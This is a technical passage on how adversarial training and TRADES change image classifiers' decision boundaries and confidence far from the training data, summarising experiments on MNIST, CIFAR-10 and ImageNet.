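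A small example shows how both findings can be true. Two positive points lie at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and a negative point lies at (0, −0.1). The horizontal line at height −0.05 separates them, which is enough for standard training. If each label must also hold within an ℓ2 distance of 0.4, a robust classifier still exists, because the three balls of radius 0.4 around the points do not overlap. But no straight line can separate these balls. Any line with both positive balls on one side also has the ball around their midpoint, (0, 0), on that side, and this ball overlaps the negative one. The robust boundary therefore has to rise over the negative point and come down again on the other side.

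The boundary is therefore more complex overall than a line, but it can still bend gently at every point because it has to go around a ball of radius 0.4 rather than a single point. A real standard network's boundary is not usually the simplest possible line. It may have many small bends that the data do not require, and robust training can remove these while adding a few large ones needed to go around the balls.

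A boundary can have low curvature at sampled points and still have a complicated overall shape. For example, a surface that bends everywhere like a sphere of radius 10 looks nearly flat within a distance of 0.5, but it turns through a right angle over a length of about 16. The minimum complexity needed to separate the balls, in turn, does not measure how much a standard network's boundary bends unnecessarily. The disagreement is mostly about the meaning of "complex", because the two approaches measure different things.

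Paiton and colleagues also found complexity that their curvature measurements don't capture. Each curvature describes the boundary between one pair of classes, but the full boundary has corners wherever three or more classes meet. They recorded which wrong classes lay across the boundary in each of the 50 directions and calculated the entropy of that mix, which is higher when there are more classes and their shares are more equal.

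In the ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes, and the average rose from 1.52 to 1.70. For deer it rose from 1.41 to 1.98, but for ships it fell from 1.74 to 1.39. The effect was weaker in the larger architecture, where entropy rose for six classes and the average rose from 1.59 to 1.66. The boundary around a typical image therefore becomes flatter and separates the image from a wider range of classes. Moving the old boundary outwards would not produce this result unless the classes behind it also changed.

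## What robust classifiers do with noise, other datasets and large changes

The margins and curvatures in the previous section describe the boundary within a few ε of a photograph or on the line between two photographs. Most of pixel space is much farther away, including random noise, pictures from unrelated datasets and heavily altered photographs. Most measurements on these inputs are of the network's confidence (the probability it gives its predicted class), which can change without the boundary moving.

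### Confidence along a ray

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network assigns a confidence near 1 to some class if we move the input far enough from the origin in almost any direction.

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within a region, the same hidden units are active everywhere, so each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Take an input x and follow the ray αx as α grows. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot leave a region and come back, because the whole segment between the two visits would then lie inside it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. There, the logit of class k is

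α(vₖ·x) + aₖ

with a fixed vector vₖ and a fixed number aₖ. For almost every x, one class has the largest vₖ·x. Its lead over the other logits grows in proportion to α, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

The theorem only requires that no two classes have the same vector vₖ in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. The theorem applies however the network was trained, including with TRADES. A penalty near the images can make the logits change more slowly, but confidence still rises, just farther from the images. With two classes, 99.9% confidence requires a difference of about 6.9 between the logits. If the difference grows from zero by 0.1 per unit of distance, the network reaches that confidence after 69 units. Halving the slope increases this distance to 138 units without changing the label.

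The predicted class depends on the vectors vₖ, so the theorem alone does not determine it. These vectors come from weights that the network also uses near the training images. In the earlier linear example, ℓ∞ adversarial training changed the label at (−3, 10) and at every input farther out on the same ray. Far enough along this ray, the standard and robust classifiers assign opposite labels, both with near certainty.

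Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a ray soon leaves the set of valid images, and the theorem does not directly apply to valid images. Hein and colleagues had to scale up random noise images by a median factor of 8.1 before a standard CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident. But the network was already confident about many valid images unlike its training data, as the second column of this table shows.

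| Inputs to a CIFAR-10 network | Mean confidence, standard training | With noise images in training | With a search around the noise images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise images | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Most confident point found near each noise image | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (other classes of photograph) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
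| Adversarial examples of test images | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

The last two columns show training methods that Hein and colleagues designed to lower confidence far from the data. Both train the network to give all ten classes equal probability on blurred noise images. ACET, in the last column, also searches an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3 around each noise image for the point of highest confidence and trains on that point.

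ACET applies a local penalty around noise instead of photographs, so its results help show how far such a penalty's effects can reach. Confidence fell sharply on house numbers, which the network never saw in training, and on adversarial examples close to CIFAR-10 photographs, but it did not fall on CIFAR-100. A local penalty can therefore change a network's output far outside the balls it covers, but not everywhere. ACET also did not prevent high confidence far out, although the median scaling factor rose from 8.1 to 45.3. Hein and colleagues did not test TRADES or adversarial training around photographs.

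### Just beyond the trained ball

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, tested networks on perturbations larger than the training radius. They let each network reject inputs below a confidence threshold, set so that it rejects at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. They ran seven attacks, many with repeated restarts, on 1,000 test images and kept the worst result for each image. The first four rows of the table give the robust error, which counts only inputs that pass the threshold. The last row gives the share of noise images that an attacker could get past the threshold by changing each pixel value by up to 0.03.

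| Inputs | Standard training | Adversarial training | TRADES | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 (used in training) | 100% | 1.7% | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03 (used in training) | 100% | 59.9% | 43.5% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.06 | 100% | 90.3% | 81.0% | 92.4% |
| Noise, CIFAR-10 networks | 83.3% | 72.5% | 76.2% | 0.0% |

On MNIST, the protection from TRADES drops sharply beyond the trained radius. An attacker can cause a confident error on 4% of the test images at the trained radius and on almost all of them at a radius one third larger. This failure is avoidable on MNIST, because another training method has produced a network that provably classifies 87% of the test images correctly under any perturbation of size up to 0.4. On CIFAR-10, the protection fades more gradually. The classifier still resists attacks at twice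 the trained radius on about 19% of the images, close to the 21.59% that Xu and colleagues measured for TRADES at 16/255.

The MNIST result is good evidence of a local effect, although it covers only the worst direction from each image. Large changes of another kind affected the same TRADES network much less. When an attacker could set a border two pixels wide to any values, the robust error was 87.7% for standard training and 0.2% for TRADES. Some of this difference may come from the architecture, because Stutz and colleagues used an existing TRADES network whose architecture differed from that of the standard network. Adversarial training on the standard network's architecture lowered the error only to 62.3%.

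Stutz and colleagues attribute the failure beyond the ball to the training target. Adversarial training demands high confidence in the correct class right up to the edge of the ball and gives the network no guidance about what to do beyond it. In their alternative, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), half of each batch consists of clean images with their ordinary labels. The other half consists of perturbed images, each with the target

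λ · (correct class) + (1 − λ) · (equal probability for every class)

where λ = (1 − ‖δ‖/ε)¹⁰ and ‖δ‖ is the ℓ∞ length of the perturbation. With ten classes, the target probability of the correct class falls from 100% at the image to 41% a tenth of the way to the edge and about 10% halfway there. The attack also changes. It looks for the perturbation that gives some wrong class the highest confidence, since those errors would pass the threshold.

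This target also avoids a conflict between neighbouring images with different labels. If two such training images are exactly ε apart, each lies in the other's ε-ball, so adversarial training assigns both labels to the same point, and the best classifier gets the rarer image wrong. CCAT's target at that distance is only equal probabilities, so the clean images determine the labels and the classifier can get both right.

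At ε = 0.4 on MNIST, CCAT reduced robust error from 100% to 11.9%. On CIFAR-10 it did slightly worse than adversarial training at ε = 0.06, so the low confidence does not always extend beyond the ball. But no attacked noise image passed the CIFAR-10 network's confidence threshold, though it had trained only on photographs and points within 0.03 of them. Like ACET, CCAT shows that local training can affect outputs far from the training data.

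These results concern confidence. Where all the probabilities are nearly equal, a tiny difference decides the label, so the label can switch anywhere in that region. CCAT's evaluation counts a rejected input as a success whatever its label, so a low robust error does not mean that the boundary has moved outwards. On noise, TRADES accepted only seven percentage points fewer inputs than the standard network, and some of that gap may be due to the difference in architecture.

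### Keeping the label when the digit changes

A robust network can also give an image the same label after the correct label has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* by editing MNIST digits until people read them as different digits.

For each of 100 test images, an algorithm found a training image of another digit, rotated and shifted it slightly to match, and moved the test image towards it by at most 0.3 or 0.4 per pixel. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of edited and unedited digits. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. The algorithm succeeded on 21% of the images at 0.3 and 37% at 0.4, while the hand edits succeeded on 26% and 88%.

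Tramèr and colleagues tested several networks on the algorithm's successful edits. An ordinary network agreed with the new human label on 33% of them at 0.3 and 51% at 0.4. A network adversarially trained with ε = 0.3 agreed on 0% and 16%. All the networks were 99% accurate on clean images.

This experiment compares labels at the same inputs, unlike the measurements of confidence. When pixels can change by up to 0.4, the ordinary and robust networks must give different labels to at least 35% of the successful edits. These images are farther from the original test image than the radius used in robust training. They are usually also far from the new digit, because a pixel that is black in one digit and white in the other can move only 0.4 of the way. The percentages come from only about 20 images at 0.3 and 40 at 0.4, and the two networks may differ in more than their training. But Tramèr and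 colleagues also trained a series of networks with ε between 0 and 0.4, and the networks' labels matched people's less often as ε grew.

In the same series, a network trained with ε = 0.2 did worse than an ordinary one on edits of 0.3 and more, which is a direct sign of change beyond the ball. This is compatible with the sudden loss of robustness just outside the trained ball on MNIST, because the margin depends on direction. The closest part of the boundary stays near the edge of the ball, but the boundary can be much farther away in the direction of the edited digits, towards another class.

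The provably robust network kept the original label on 96% of the 100 edits made by the algorithm at 0.4, but agreed with people on only 63% of them. On the 50 edits made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof that its label does not change within 0.4 is correct, but the digit itself can change within that distance.

Tramèr and colleagues explain how such a network can still be accurate on test images. The digits in MNIST are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so the dataset leaves out many images that a person could still read. A feature can therefore predict the class well in MNIST without defining it. For example, the number of pixels brighter than one half helps to identify an 8, and changing each pixel by 0.4 hardly alters that number.

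In a simplified version of their model, the true label is the sign of the first coordinate, which is always ½ or −½. The second coordinate is 1 or −1, and in the curated dataset it nearly always has the same sign as the first. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate withstands changes below 0.5, while one that uses only the second withstands changes up to 0.99. Training with a large ε therefore favours the second coordinate. This rotates the boundary by 90 degrees, so the two classifiers disagree wherever the coordinates have opposite signs, even far from the data.

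Training with rotated and shifted digits made the robust networks agree with people more often, but still less often than an ordinary network did. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only vision dataset on which networks could withstand such large perturbations. For CIFAR-10, they warn that training with ε = 32/255 may already be too much. This radius, about 0.125, is more than half of 0.212, the smallest distance between training images of different classes, so the balls around some images with different labels would overlap.

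### Images made by following the gradient

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, made much larger changes to images. They repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise an adversarially trained ResNet-50's score for a chosen class, and the results look like pictures of that class. With an ordinary network, changes too small for people to see can change the prediction, and earlier work on visualising its classes relied on extra constraints to get recognisable pictures.

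The changes can be far larger than any perturbation in training. On CIFAR-10, the training radius was 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, and the search for new images could move up to 30 from its starting point. On Restricted ImageNet, the training radius was 3.5, and the search could move up to 40 to generate new images and up to 300 to turn existing photographs into other classes. A search may stop before reaching these limits. Santurkar and colleagues generated varied images by starting from blurry random ones, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the target class.

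The network therefore has useful gradients well outside the ε-balls around its training images. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) compares robust and ordinary classifiers more directly, using their gradients to steer a diffusion model as it gradually turns noise into a picture. With the same random seed and target class, the robust classifier gave better pictures. However, classifiers used this way are normally trained on partly noisy images, so the noise is not entirely new to them.

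A gradient gives the direction in which a score rises fastest. Away from the boundary, two networks can have different gradients and still assign the same labels. For example, one network's score for "zebra" might rise when stripes appear, and another's might rise with an invisible pattern of pixels, while both label the same photographs "horse". The gradient matters for labels where the path crosses the boundary, because the gradient of the difference between the two leading logits is perpendicular to the boundary there. If that gradient points towards stripes in one network and towards an invisible pattern in the other, their boundaries have different orientations where the path crosses them.

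The synthesis experiments do not compare the two networks' labels on the same distant images. The robust network gives each picture its target label because the search optimizes for that label, and the same search on an ordinary network would also reach it. A standard network may also give the robust network's pictures their target labels. Santurkar and colleagues measured quality with the Inception Score, which is high when a separate, ordinarily trained network gives one class a high probability for each picture and predicts many different classes overall. On ImageNet, their pictures scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time.

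That Inception Score probably exaggerates the pictures' quality. Santurkar and colleagues point out that the pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which often produce confident predictions in other networks too. On a second measure, which compares generated pictures with real ones, they scored 36.0 and BigGAN scored 7.4, where lower is better. The Inception Score also does not measure whether the other network predicts the intended class, so it is only weak evidence that the two networks agree. It still illustrates why recognisable pictures are not evidence that distant labels have changed.

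The gradients are not always meaningful to people either. A network trained to distinguish horses from zebras with ℓ∞ robustness seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and changing zebra images along its gradient did not turn them into plausible horses.

### Corrupted, shifted and unrelated datasets

Corrupted photographs are a milder test. Blur, noise and compression leave the true class intact but can change some pixels by far more than ε. Stutz and colleagues report these errors, again only for inputs that pass the confidence threshold:

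| Test images | Standard training | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MNIST, corrupted | 32.8% | 17.6% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 7.4% | 18.3% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 12.3% | 19.6% | 15.0% |

On corrupted digits, networks trained with either robust method make far fewer errors than those with standard training. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images they make more errors, but corruption raises their error rate less, by 1.8 points for TRADES and 1.3 for adversarial training, compared with 4.9 for standard training. Errors depend on the labels the networks assign, so these differences suggest that the boundary has also moved among corrupted images. They don't give an exact minimum number of changed labels, because the networks may reject different images.

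*Generalist++* (2025) compares the two robust methods on corrupted images without such a threshold. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 had 75.20% accuracy with adversarial training and 75.12% with TRADES at β = 1. A wider network had 74.83% with adversarial training and 76.66% with TRADES. On CIFAR-100, TRADES was 2.7 to 4.5 points more accurate. The choice of method therefore matters fairly little on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, at least when β is small.

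Robust training can also improve results when the data change. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) compares it with ordinary training on recordings from different regions. On unperturbed validation recordings, two network designs reached mean average precisions of 0.47 and 0.49 with ordinary training, and substantially higher values with well-chosen adversarial training. This measure depends on how the network ranks recordings for each species, so the improvement shows that scores on unseen recordings changed, but not how many predicted labels did.

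Images from datasets that share no classes with the training data have no correct label, so researchers usually test whether a network's scores distinguish them from ordinary images. The standard measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen ordinary image gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unrelated one. Random guessing gives 50%.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 56 ImageNet networks that shared the ResNet-50 architecture but were trained differently. It applied 21 methods for detecting out-of-distribution images to eight unrelated datasets, which ranged from unfamiliar species to handwritten digits. Among networks no more accurate than the ordinary baseline (76.19%), detection tended to improve with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Most of these networks were adversarially trained. Krumpl and colleagues note that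 adversarial training lowers accuracy and shrinks the differences between logits.

This comparison holds the architecture fixed, unlike many others. But AUROC depends on the scores of both ordinary and unrelated images. If a network's confidence falls from 99% to 70% on ordinary images and stays at 80% on unrelated ones, detection gets much worse even though nothing has changed far from the data. Compressed logits on ordinary images could therefore explain at least part of the result. The result also doesn't show whether unrelated images get different labels.

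Other work suggests that robustness does not carry over well to unrelated images. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) reports that a small perturbation can still make an adversarially trained classifier mistake an ordinary image for an unfamiliar one, or the reverse. The paper attributes this to training without unrelated images and reports the same weakness in HAT, the variation of TRADES that uses helper examples.

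*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) adapts the TRADES objective to a detector that separates familiar from unfamiliar images, and searches for perturbations around both kinds during training. It also adds a helper term like the one in HAT. Its average AUROC was 3.15 points higher than the next best method's without an attack and 7.07 points higher under attack. Because *HALO* makes several changes at once, this improvement does not isolate the effect of training around unfamiliar images. But Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue from a motivating example that broad robustness requires training with attacks on both kinds of image, as we would expect if the effect of TRADES on confidence were largely local.

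### Finding the boundary far from the data

To test whether the boundary itself moves among such inputs, we need a way to locate it there. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, propose drawing random points from a region and counting how many lie within a small distance of the boundary. If that distance is small enough, the share of points that lie within it is roughly proportional to the size of the boundary in the region. The region can be the neighbourhood of the training data, the space between classes or the whole cube of valid images.

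Burfitt and colleagues look for the boundary near each point with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of the kind that PGD repeats and uses only the sign of the loss gradient at each pixel. They warn that this can fail far from the training data, especially in networks that have trained for a long time, because many gradients there are so small that the computer returns zero.

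The softmax function makes this likely. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is proportional to one minus the confidence, so it shrinks towards zero as the confidence approaches one. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so it can still move when the gradient is small. But a gradient of exactly zero has no sign, so the attack does not move and fails to detect the boundary, however close it is.

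The problem could distort a comparison between standard and robust training. If a standard network is more confident on noise than a robust one, the attack fails on it more often and its boundary looks smaller than it is. The robust network's boundary could then appear to have grown even if it has not moved. Burfitt and colleagues recommend a different attack for such regions. Their experiments vary dropout rather than robustness training, so they do not settle the question for TRADES.

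Comparing the networks' labels directly would avoid the need for gradients. Running a standard network and a TRADES network on the same 10,000 random noise images would estimate how often they disagree on such noise to within about one percentage point, whatever the input dimension. The disagreement between two standard networks trained with different random seeds would provide a baseline. The same comparison would work on photographs from an unrelated dataset, where the networks could disagree much more or much less often than on noise.
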